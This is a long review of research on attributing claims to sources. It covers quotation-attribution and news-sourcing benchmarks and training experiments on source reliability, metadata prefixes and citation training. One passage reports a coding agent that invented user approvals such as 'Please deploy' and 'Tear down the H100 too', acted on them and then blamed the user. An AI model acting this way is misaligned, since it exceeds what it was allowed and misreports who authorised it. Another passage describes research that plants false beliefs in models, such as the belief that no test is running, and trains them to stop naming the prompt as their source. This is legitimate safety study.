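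The prompts did not name the author, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. When asked directly for the author of each of 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, even the strongest models were right only about 25% to 27% of the time. This result is weak evidence about summaries of news articles, because the articles usually name the speaker.

### Finding the speaker in a novel

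Novels provide a test in which the text usually contains enough information to identify the speaker. Vishnubhotla, Hammond and Hirst (2022), in *The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus*, collected 35,978 quotations from 22 novels. Two literature students labelled the speakers in each novel and then resolved their disagreements. The quotations fall into three types, illustrated here from *Pride and Prejudice*:

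- Explicit quotations (about 33%) come with the speaker's name, as in "replied Elizabeth".
- Anaphoric quotations (29%) come with a pronoun or description, as in "he soon afterwards added".
- Implicit quotations (37%) come with no indication of the speaker, so the reader has to follow the conversation.

Many systems attribute a quotation in two steps. They link it to a nearby mention of a person, such as "she", and then link the mention to a character. For example, the first speaker in *Pride and Prejudice* is "his lady", and a system has to work out that this is Mrs Bennet, whom the narrator doesn't name until the second chapter. On average, the two leading systems in 2022 attributed 62% and 63% of quotations to the right character.

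Michel, Attali and Epure (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, reached 94.5% with ModernBERT, a small model that analyses text but doesn't write it. For each quotation *q*, their system gives every nearby mention *m* a score *s*(*q*, *m*) and chooses the highest. Training reduces

L(*q*) = −log [ Σ*ₘ*∈G exp *s*(*q*, *m*) / Σ*ₘ*∈M exp *s*(*q*, *m*) ],

where M is the set of all nearby mentions and G contains those that refer to the true speaker. The system can therefore choose either "Elizabeth" or "she" for something Elizabeth says. Scoring all the quotations in a long passage together, instead of one at a time, raised accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5%.

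The table compares this system with the 2024 system BookNLP+ and with Llama 3 8B, a general language model that also attributes all the quotations in a passage together. The scores cover characters the novel mentions at least ten times.

| System | All quotations | Explicit | Anaphoric | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookNLP+ | 78.5% | 98.6% | 70.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.8% | 94.9% | 93.1% | 81.8% |
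| ModernBERT, scoring quotations together | 94.5% | 99.3% | 95.5% | 89.3% |

Llama did worse than BookNLP+ when the narrator named the speaker, but much better when the narrator didn't. Implicit quotations were the hardest for all three systems. Even at 94.5% accuracy, a system would attribute about 90 of the 1,708 quotations in *Pride and Prejudice* to the wrong character.

The test is also easier than reading an unfamiliar book, because the researchers supplied the list of characters and marked where each quotation began and ended. A model may have been trained on famous novels and commentary on them. To check for this, *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2024) added 1,530 quotations from a novel that was published after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. The 2026 comparison used only the 22 older novels, and Llama 3 8B is far smaller than today's leading models.

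### Finding the sources in a news article

Reporters often paraphrase their sources, so a system that looks only for quotation marks will miss many attributions. Students at Santa Clara University marked 645 sourced statements in 43 news articles for *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, Shi and Fang, 2026), and only 43% of the statements contained a direct quotation.

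The researchers then asked 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to find the statements and describe the source of each one. The description included a "source justification", the words in the article that explain why the reporter used that source. These words often indicate how the source knows, for example by mentioning that the person witnessed an event or lived through the problem.

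| Task | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Find the sourced statement | 84% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 62% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Give the type of source, such as a person or document | 93% (ChatGPT-4o) | 88% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Name the source | 90% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 80% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Give the source's title | 89% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 80% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Find the source justification | 56% (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 28% (Llama 4 Maverick) |

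Three of the 13 models found at least 80% of the statements, which Vincent and colleagues treat as a rough minimum for practical use. The other four scores seem to cover only the statements that a model found. ChatGPT-4o, for example, found 73% of the statements but scored 93% on the type of source, which would be impossible if missed statements counted as errors. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro both found the statement and correctly named its source about 67% of the time (0.84 × 0.80). It may have scored lowest on names because it found more of the difficult statements.

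The models did well with "said", "according to" and quotation marks. They had more trouble with paraphrases, less common verbs and unnamed groups. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B all missed a sentence that began "Several of them said they were confused by the arrests". They also missed one in which a university regent "stressed" that she was speaking for herself, not the university. A summary that omitted the regent's statement could attribute her opinion to the university.

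Source justifications were the hardest part, and the top score of 56% may be only slightly better than always leaving the field blank. About half of the statements had no justification in the article, so a model that left every field blank would score about 50% if a correct blank counts as a right answer.

The researchers tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with reasoning turned off. Newer models might do better, particularly on justifications, which can appear several paragraphs away from the statement.

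### Who said what in a conversation

Each message in a chat has a label showing whether the user or the model wrote it, so a system shouldn't have to guess. *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), by the programmer Gareth Dwyer, describes two cases in which this went wrong. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Dwyer had turned off the checks that make it ask for permission.

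In the first case, Dwyer asked for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude Code listed five typos, then generated the message "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the second case, Claude Code asked whether to continue a search for cheap flights, then answered as if it were Dwyer and ended the search.

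In *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer added similar reports from other users. In one, Claude wrote the instruction "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a rented AI chip, and then claimed that the user had given it. In another, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval.

Dwyer blamed the harness, the software around the model that collects and labels messages. If the harness had labeled the model's own text as the user's, then "that was your message" matched the label the model received. But after the article reached the top of the programmers' forum Hacker News, readers reported similar mistakes with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. The mistakes seemed more common in conversations close to the maximum length a model can handle.

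Those reports make it less likely that a fault in one company's harness explains all the cases. Ye and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends more on style than on labels, which also suggests that the model could be at fault. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model can write what the user would probably say next, and the harness can then fail to mark that text as the model's.

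A log of the labels the model received could show where the mistake began in a particular case, but Dwyer's screenshots show only the messages as displayed. Neither article includes a reply from Anthropic. In January, Dwyer hoped the company would fix the problem and publish an explanation, but didn't expect it to.

These cases can't show how common the error is, because nobody counted the conversations in which it didn't happen. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not again for months, and suspected that people notice it only when an agent gives itself permission to do something harmful. A popular post also attracts similar stories from many users, so even a rare error can look widespread.

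## Do models learn less from unreliable sources during training?

They can. In small finetuning experiments, models learned less from a source whose earlier claims had conflicted with the rest of the training data. But when researchers varied how credible a generated document's author seemed, models learned the same false claims about equally well.

Discounting a source is harder during training than in a prompt. If a prompt contains "According to a gossip site, the bridge is closed", the model has both the label and the claim available when it answers. If that sentence was instead one of billions in the training data, a user may later ask whether the bridge is closed without mentioning the site. The label can then affect the answer only if it changed what the model learned from the claim, or if the model recalls it along with the claim.

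The training objective doesn't directly reward learning less from unreliable sources, and researchers know little about how models handle contradictory training data. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that very few studies have examined conflicts within the training data, though many have examined conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory.

### Random tags as sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used sources with no reputation. They finetuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on six facts, such as occupation and nationality, about each of 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with invented aliases, so a training example might ask what "xyz" did and give the answer "queen".

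Separate documents defined the aliases. Each document consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag was a random six-character string that stood for a source. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the questions and answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might identify "abc" as Socrates when the answers described someone who had lived in Britain.

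The finetuning had two stages, with different people and aliases in each. The other 1,040 people served as comparison groups.

| Stage and tag | People | Do the definitions fit the answers? | Does the model train on the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, reliable tag | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| One, unreliable tag | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| Two, reliable tag | 320 | Yes | No |
| Two, unreliable tag | 320 | Yes | No |
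| Two, new tag | 320 | Yes | No |

In stage one, the model could learn which tag marked reliable definitions. In stage two, it was trained only on definitions, all of them correct, so the tag was its only clue to their reliability. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases without showing any tag.

The model answered more questions correctly about aliases introduced with the reliable tag than about those introduced with the other tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the experiment 20 times, with new tags, aliases and groups each time, and describe the differences as "small but significant". They show the sizes only in graphs. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model was right less often overall, but the gap between the two tags was wider.

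They call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary training produced it without anyone aiming for it. The model predicted the words of both kinds of definition equally well during training, and the difference appeared only when it had to use the definitions.

The model still learned something from definitions with the unreliable tag. In stage one, it answered questions about those aliases slightly worse than questions about aliases with no definition, so the false definitions had misled it a little, even though ignoring them would have helped it predict the training questions.

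Tags had an effect even when they weren't perfectly reliable. The researchers varied how often each tag's definitions matched the answers, and the gap grew as the tags became more informative. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on the evidence. It learned more from the reliable tag's few false definitions than from the unreliable tag's few true ones, even though it had trained on questions that showed which definitions were true.

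The effect also grew with model size and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. Larger models may do better partly because they have learned more about the people involved. A model can't detect that a definition of "abc" as Socrates is wrong unless it has learned that Socrates didn't live in Britain. The same effect appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. On a harder set of questions about films and books, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it.

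The effect doesn't require prior knowledge, though, since it also appeared weakly in a small model trained from scratch on definitions that linked aliases to numbers. When the researchers gave that model more training questions about each alias, it could easily reach 99% accuracy, and the definitions stopped making a difference because the model could learn enough from the questions alone.

When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. If the model had learned to favour the reliable source, it should have done worse on definitions from an unknown source. Discounting the unreliable tag could explain why that tag came last, but not why the reliable tag came second. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did best on definitions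 with the reliable tag.

### How a tag could affect learning

Training on a definition changes the weights, and this may or may not improve the model's answers to related questions. Let *d* be the gradient of the loss on the definition, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise this loss fastest. Let *q* be the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias. Under the simplest training rule, a step of size η moves the weights by −η*d*, and the loss on the question changes by about

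−η(*d* · *q*).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, *d* · *q* is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn to reproduce the definition without changing its answer.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients after stage one, on definitions and questions the model had not yet trained on. The definition and question gradients were better aligned when the definition had the reliable tag. Stage one had therefore changed the model so that new claims from that source would affect its answers more.

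It is less clear why stage one produced this alignment. Training on small batches of examples tends to favour weights for which different examples have similar gradients, so larger batches should weaken the effect. They did, and the effect practically disappeared when each step used almost all the data. But the models also learned less of everything with large batches, so the test is inconclusive.

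Another possibility is that the model stores definitions from the two sources differently and learns to retrieve only the useful ones. To test this, the researchers trained a probe to predict which tag had come with an alias's definition, using the model's activations as it read a question about that alias. The probe did no better than chance when the definitions had the usual order of tag, alias and name, but it succeeded when the alias came before the tag.

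The order probably matters because a model learns to predict what comes next. In training, it practises producing the tag (qwerty) from the alias (xyz) only when the alias comes first, as in "xyz qwerty Cleopatra" but not "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The model learned more from the reliable source in both orders, so it didn't seem to need the tag when answering.

If the probe failed because the model doesn't retain the source, then a source can affect how strongly a model learns a claim even though the model can't recall it. This differs from the sleeper effect, in which people's distrust of a claim from a bad source fades once they stop connecting the two. Later correction would also be difficult, because if the unreliable source turned out to be right, the model would have no record of which claims to reconsider. However, a simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complex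 form.

For comparison, the researchers also put definitions directly before the questions. After training, the model used new definitions with the reliable tag and ignored those with the unreliable one. It discounted unreliable definitions much more completely when they were in the prompt than when it had learned them during training.

### Two news outlets

In the tag experiment, no two sources disagreed about the same alias. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested what a model learns when sources do disagree. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For example, TechNews might report that a chatbot answers in German, and BusinessNews that it does something else.

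For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no outlet attached, each agreeing with one of the two outlets. The reliability of TechNews was the share of these descriptions that matched its own. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on all the descriptions and then asked it what the other 20 chatbots do. The table gives averages over five training runs.

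| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

The model nearly always repeated the more reliable outlet's description. When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model did so more often than if it had matched the proportions in its training data. This is sensible if it has to give one answer, but users can't tell whether a claim comes from a source that is always right or one that is right three times in four.

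These results look much stronger than the "small but significant" effect of the tags. GPT-3 is about 60 times as large as Pythia 2.8B, which may have helped. This test also made two descriptions compete for one answer, so even a slight preference for one outlet could decide the answer almost every time. In the tag experiment, each alias had only one definition, so an effect could appear only if the model learned less from a claim that nothing contradicted.

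The model also had an easier task than judging truth. It may have learned that descriptions without an outlet usually copy TechNews, and then written more like them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests a more generous explanation, that in both this experiment and the tag experiment the model infers a source's reliability because this would explain the rest of the data. The two explanations predict the same answers here. Researchers could distinguish them by testing whether the model acts on the reliable outlet's claims, for instance by answering in German when it plays the chatbot. Berglund and colleagues tried this, but their early results were inconclusive.

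### Documents that all agree

Researchers can also test this with more natural text, using synthetic document finetuning. They choose a claim, usually a false one, and have a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true. They then train another model on those documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how firmly models hold such claims. In most experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 documents about one claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

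The trained models often used the claim without being reminded of it. One model that had learned the false baking temperature used it when writing software for an oven. Models usually kept to plausible false claims when told that their training had included something false, and when another model argued against the claims for four turns. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were less stable.

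Slocum and colleagues then tested whether it mattered who seemed to be making the claim. They had a model revise the finished documents in four ways:

- naming well-known, credible people and institutions
- naming believable but fictional ones
- removing all affiliations and signs of credibility
- replacing technical language with everyday language

The first three versions produced about the same level of belief. Everyday language reduced belief on some tests, especially one in which the model had to judge highly technical passages. But the everyday wording also made the documents more generic, so a loss of authority alone may not explain the drop.

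The content of the documents mattered more. In another experiment, the researchers started with documents that contradicted the intended story in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Belief rose substantially when they removed the contradictions or stated the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic raised it much less.

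The large number of documents may have hidden an effect of credibility. The credibility test used the full set of 40,000, but the models already showed high belief in the more plausible claims by 10,000. A learner that starts with odds of a million to one against a claim, and treats every document as independent evidence, would reach even odds after 20 documents from a famous institution if each one doubled the odds in favour. It would need 145 documents from unknown authors if each one raised the odds by only 10%. Either way, it would be convinced by the end of 40,000 documents. A fairer test would compare the sources at around 2,000 documents, when belief was only starting to appear.

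### A track record or the look of authority

The findings on tags and on synthetic documents are compatible because only the tag experiment's training data showed which sources were reliable. In stage one of that experiment, 2,000 definitions came with questions that showed whether each definition was right. The tag had no obvious meaning, but it predicted which definitions would be useful. In the synthetic documents, a famous university looked authoritative, but every source made the same claim and no document showed any of them to be wrong, so the data gave the model no reason to learn more from one source than from another.

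This doesn't remove all the tension. Well-known institutions had appeared many times in Llama's pretraining data, where their claims presumably fitted other text better than those of random authors. If pretraining had taught Llama to learn more from such institutions, their names should have made some difference. They made none, which suggests that any such tendency was weak or that 40,000 agreeing documents overwhelmed it. The tendency may also depend more on style than on names. The everyday-language result fits this, as does Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis that models group truthful authors by features such as formality.

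In all these experiments, a reliable source is one that agrees with the rest of the training data, even if that data is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could lead models to learn more from the wrong sources.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, shows how little protection training offers against consistent errors when the data has no source labels. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability that the model gave to all the solutions under comparison:

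share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ*ᵢ* P(false*ᵢ*)].

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score exactly 50%.

The share reached 59% in a model with 86 million parameters when the errors were random. It stayed between 44% and 49% in models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters when a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem. It fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The models therefore did not favor correct mathematics over a consistent false rule. They did slightly favor the correct solution over another false rule, which changed only the first step of a calculation, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference.

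Krestnikov compared errors that models could learn to predict with errors they couldn't, drawing both from the same list of possible wrong answers. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell from about 55% with unpredictable errors to 43% with predictable ones. Learnable patterns in the false answers thus made them harder to filter out.

For a model to discount a false source whose claims are consistent with each other, the training data has to link those claims and show that they are wrong. A label can link them, but the model will learn to discount them only if other text contradicts the source often enough. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the tag or two-outlet experiments with a much larger model or realistic documents. A useful experiment would give two named outlets different records of accuracy on ordinary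 news, then introduce the same new claim in synthetic documents from each.

### A tag that is always right

Models can also learn to accept claims that carry a particular label. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger trained models to treat anything in a special field of the prompt as their own knowledge. Safety researchers sometimes want a model to hold a false belief during a test, such as the belief that nobody is testing it. Synthetic document finetuning can produce such a belief, but it needs a new training run for each set of beliefs.

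Sutradhar and Roger instead trained a single model on documents about many claims, most of them false. Some training examples began with a field containing a claim, followed by a document that treated the claim as true. In other examples, the field was empty or contained something irrelevant. The training loss counted only the words of the document, so the model learned to use the field to predict what followed. The researchers included some true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the field as a sign of falsehood.

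They then put new false facts in the field and asked about them. They counted Qwen3 8B as believing a fact if it acted on the fact and neither its answer nor its reasoning mentioned the field or the prompt. On simple questions, it did so 9% of the time before the special training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

The number of different facts mattered more than the number of documents about each. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, the belief rate was 21% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. This makes sense if the model was learning a general rule about the field, since each new fact is another case in which the field correctly predicted the document. Like the reliable tag, the field gave the model no reason to trust it except its record in training.

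The training also made the model less likely to attribute false facts to the prompt that supplied them. When the original model accepted a false fact in the field, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. The trained model often presented the fact as its own knowledge, and sometimes invented authorities to support it and dismissed the true account as out of date. The trained model cited the prompt more often for events after its training data ended.

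Sutradhar and Roger checked whether the model still represented these facts as false by translating activations from its middle layers into words and counting terms such as "false" and "incorrect". A false fact in the field produced more of these terms in the original model than in the trained model, where it produced about as few as a true fact did. For false statements elsewhere in the prompt, the trained model's count was lower than the original's but not close to zero, so its acceptance of false statements depended partly on the field.

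The beliefs were less robust than those from ordinary synthetic document finetuning. When a user insisted that reliable sources said the opposite, the model gave up the claim more often than a model trained on documents about that claim alone. The experiments used fairly small models (7 to 27 billion parameters), and most of the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false facts from two public datasets, belief rose in the same way but stayed lower.

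In a final stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on a fact without citing the prompt. The model then cited the prompt less often on other kinds of questions too. They acknowledge that this stage may have taught the model to stop mentioning its source without changing how much it believed the claim.

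## How could training data record the source of each claim?

Developers could mark sources in training text by putting a prefix on each document, teaching the model to output a document's identifier, or tagging every claim with who asserts it and on what grounds. The table shows how each method would apply to a newspaper article that contains the sentence "Ana Ruiz, an engineer, said that two cables had corroded".

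| Level | Example of a label | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Document prefix | The newspaper's web address, before the article | The publisher |
| Identifier to output | The article's title, after the model's answer | The document |
| Claim tag | "Ruiz; saw it", next to the sentence | The speaker and her grounds |

Researchers have tested prefixes and identifiers, but the claim tags described below are only a proposal. Two experiments used a method similar to claim tagging, repeating a document's identifier throughout its text.

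### Early document prefixes

In 2019 Nitish Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce released CTRL, a model that had learned from documents with "control codes" in front of them, such as the site a text came from. A user could supply a code to get text in the style of that source. The codes also worked in reverse, since

P(source | text) ∝ P(text | source) × P(source).

This gives the kind of source that would probably write a text. It doesn't show where the model learned a claim.

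Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether labelling useful text helps a model store the facts in it. They trained models on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of this knowledge each model stored. When seven out of every eight tokens were junk, storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting one special token in front of the useful documents reduced the loss to a factor of 2, although nothing in the training specified what the token meant.

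Those figures are for facts that appeared 100 times in training. More repetition made up for much of the loss, but without the token, a model trained on the facts 1,000 times amid the junk still stored about 1.3 times less than one trained on them 100 times with no junk. The junk was text with little worth remembering rather than false text, so the experiment tested how much models remember, not whether they can tell true claims from false ones.

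### Web addresses

Metadata conditioning means training a model on documents preceded by facts about them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each web page's domain name before its text. They calculated the training loss only on the text, so the models learned to use the domain name but not to predict it. They left the domain names out for the last 10% of training because people normally use a model without supplying one.

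A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens with addresses, averaged 56.7% on ten tests, including TruthfulQA. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's score, then the score of the model trained with addresses.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
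|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5, 51.7 | 39.2, 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7, 56.7 | 35.2, 38.5 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2, 59.8 | 38.1, 36.4 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8, 58.4 | 35.2, 35.0 |

The average score rose at every model size, but the TruthfulQA score rose at only one. On two other collections of web text, the 1.6-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA score rose by 2.2 and 7.5 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a score near 37% on 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

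TruthfulQA is also hard to interpret for models this small, because a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better-informed model. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.1% after a tenth of its training to 35.2% at the end, as would be expected if it was learning popular misconceptions. A version that saw addresses throughout, with no unlabelled phase, scored 41.0%, but its average over the ten tests was only 50.3%.

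When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7%. Marking which documents belong together was enough, just as random tags were enough in the experiments on reliable and unreliable definitions. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to favour useful sources, or may simply organise its knowledge better, regardless of the sources' quality. The second explanation would give no reason to expect more truthful answers.

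Users can also put a web address in the prompt. On a test of common sense, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of an imageboard known for offensive posts. An invented fact-checking address raised the model's TruthfulQA score by 1.6 points, but it also raised the ordinary model's score by 1.9 points, so that gain didn't depend on training with addresses.

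### Other labels

It isn't clear how general the savings are. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared full web addresses, labels for topic and format, and a score for how educational each page was. They left the label empty in a random 10% of cases instead of keeping unlabelled text for the end of training.

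Only the addresses sped up training. With them, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the final scores were almost equal (46.9% and 46.7%). The researchers also tried the method with a final unlabelled phase and found no improvement over ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models or evaluation software could explain this.

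Finer labels worked better than coarse ones. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used a quality score with ten times as many levels, which saved as much training data as URLs did. Detailed topic labels saved about 20% of the data, as did putting some labels at the end of a document and training the model to predict them. Combining the URL with the quality score brought no further gain.

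The quality score came from a classifier that rated educational value rather than reliability, so a clear, well-organised page can score highly even if it is wrong.

*Beyond URLs* also used probes to test whether models could tell 13 *Guardian* journalists apart by their articles. Models trained with web addresses or detailed topic labels did best, and the ordinary model did worst. This gives some support to the idea that source labels help a model recognise types of author, which Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis requires. However, neither of these two studies measured truthfulness; their nine tests covered general knowledge, common sense and language.

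### When the label is missing

A model can come to depend on its labels. The version trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for the ordinary model. Gao and colleagues avoided this by including a phase of training without labels.

When a label gives the type of source, the model gets less practice at inferring the type from the text.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Five two-way choices determined each grammar, and a label revealed none, one, three or all five of them. Half of the training strings had no label. The researchers then gave the models the beginnings of unlabelled strings and measured how often the models completed them grammatically.

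| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given a five-token prompt, the models trained with detailed labels almost always failed, and probes of their activations recovered the grammar no better than chance. With longer prompts, they caught up, and the models trained with partial labels did slightly better than the model trained without labels. Average prediction loss on unlabelled text was about the same for all the models, so a developer who tracked only that loss would have missed the problem.

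The damage seems smaller on real text, perhaps because a few words of English reveal more about their source than a few symbols from a grammar. In Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's experiment, training with addresses didn't lower scores on prompts without examples, though training with the quality score lowered them by about a point. But a short question such as "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" contains little to suggest whether a doctor or a casual poster should answer it. Tests of whether labels improve truthfulness should therefore include short questions with no label.

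### Teaching a model to cite its training data

A prefix can change a model's answer without giving the user a source to check. In source-aware training, the model learns to name a document that supports its answer. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, did this in five steps:

1. They generated 100,000 documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".
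2. They inserted the identifier at the start of the document, at the end, or after every sentence.
3. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents. When they packed several documents together, they stopped the model from looking across them, since this would have linked an identifier to another document's facts.
4. They finetuned the model on questions about half the documents. Each response gave the answer and then the identifier.
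5. They asked about the other half, which the model had seen only in pretraining. The software let it output only identifiers that existed.

If *z* is the question, *r* the answer and *c* the identifier, step 4 trains the model to maximise

log P(*r* | *z*) + log P(*c* | *r*, *z*).

The model therefore answers first and then looks for a document to go with the answer.

The placement of the identifier made a large difference. With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those answers, or about 42% of all questions. A single identifier at the start or end of the document worked poorly. An identifier at the start never trains the model to produce it from a fact, and one at the end trains the model to produce it only when given the whole document, whereas a question supplies just one fact.

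Repeating the identifier added about 80% to the training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Khalifa and colleagues also tried putting the identifier only at the end of each document and teaching the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This gave reasonable citations and harmed the model less, but made every answer longer.

Even the repeated identifiers worked well only with data augmentation, which here meant training on several versions of each document with its sentences in different orders. If the sentences always come in the same order, the model can learn that the identifier follows that particular sequence. Shuffling them keeps every fact with its identifier but changes the sequence, so the model has to connect the identifier to the facts themselves. Copying the facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations, probably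 because it gave the model no extra practice linking a fact to the right document.

### Citing real documents

The biographies used uniform sentences, and each fact appeared in only one document. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of invented documents that the models couldn't have seen before. They identified each document by its title, and used a language model to write titles for the many web pages that had no usable one.

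Adding the title to each passage was no longer enough, and repeating it after every fact hardly helped. The researchers therefore generated two kinds of training examples. In forward examples, a question named a document and asked about its contents. In backward examples, the model answered from several related documents and cited a title for each statement. The table shows what percentage of Qwen 2.5 7B's citations matched the right document.

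| Training | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|
| Title at the end of each passage | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Title after each fact | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Forward practice | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| Backward practice | 30.8% | 21.6% |
| Both | 32.6% | 24.4% |

These scores may be slightly too low, because another document can sometimes support the same answer. GPT-4.1, which had none of this training, scored 93% for its answers about the scientific papers but cited none of the papers correctly. Unlike the Qwen models, it could invent titles.

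In a separate test, extra training passes over the invented documents raised the model's accuracy in naming a document's title, when given the full text, from 27% to 75%. But its accuracy in citing sources for its own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With both kinds of practice, the figures were 95% and 54%.

Some of this success came from guessing based on titles. Citations were right 56% of the time when the correct document's title closely resembled the question and answer. They were still right 40% of the time when many other titles were a closer match, so the model had also learned links between facts and documents.

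The practice material added 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original 390-million-token collection. Huang and colleagues argue that the extra training is needed only once, while a system that searches for documents has to read about 130 times as many input tokens for each question. Citing from search results still worked better than citing from memory when the search was good, but worse when it was poor. Combining the two generally worked best.

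An identifier links a claim to a document but not to the speaker who made it. If an article quotes a contractor who says a bridge is unsafe, a user can't tell from a correct citation of the article whether the newspaper or the contractor vouches for the claim.

### A tag on every claim

A claim tag would record that difference. The table shows how a person might tag an invented news paragraph, one sentence per row.

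| Sentence | Who asserts it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The council closed Mill Bridge on Monday. | Reporter | Not stated |
| Ana Ruiz, an engineer who inspected it on Sunday, said that two cables had corroded. | Ruiz | Saw it |
| According to a council memo, a contractor had warned of rust in March. | Contractor, through the memo | Not stated |
| Lorries had ignored the weight limit for years, residents say. | Unnamed residents | Not stated |
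| The bridge will probably stay shut until spring. | Reporter | Inferred, or told by someone |

A 10-token prefix adds 10 / 500 = 2% to the length of a 500-token document. If the document has 25 sentences, a 4-token tag on each adds 25 × 4 / 500 = 20%. At these rates, a trillion tokens of text would gain 20 billion tokens from prefixes or 200 billion from sentence tags. To offset the extra tokens from sentence tags through faster learning alone, tagged training would have to reach the same performance with about 17% fewer documents.

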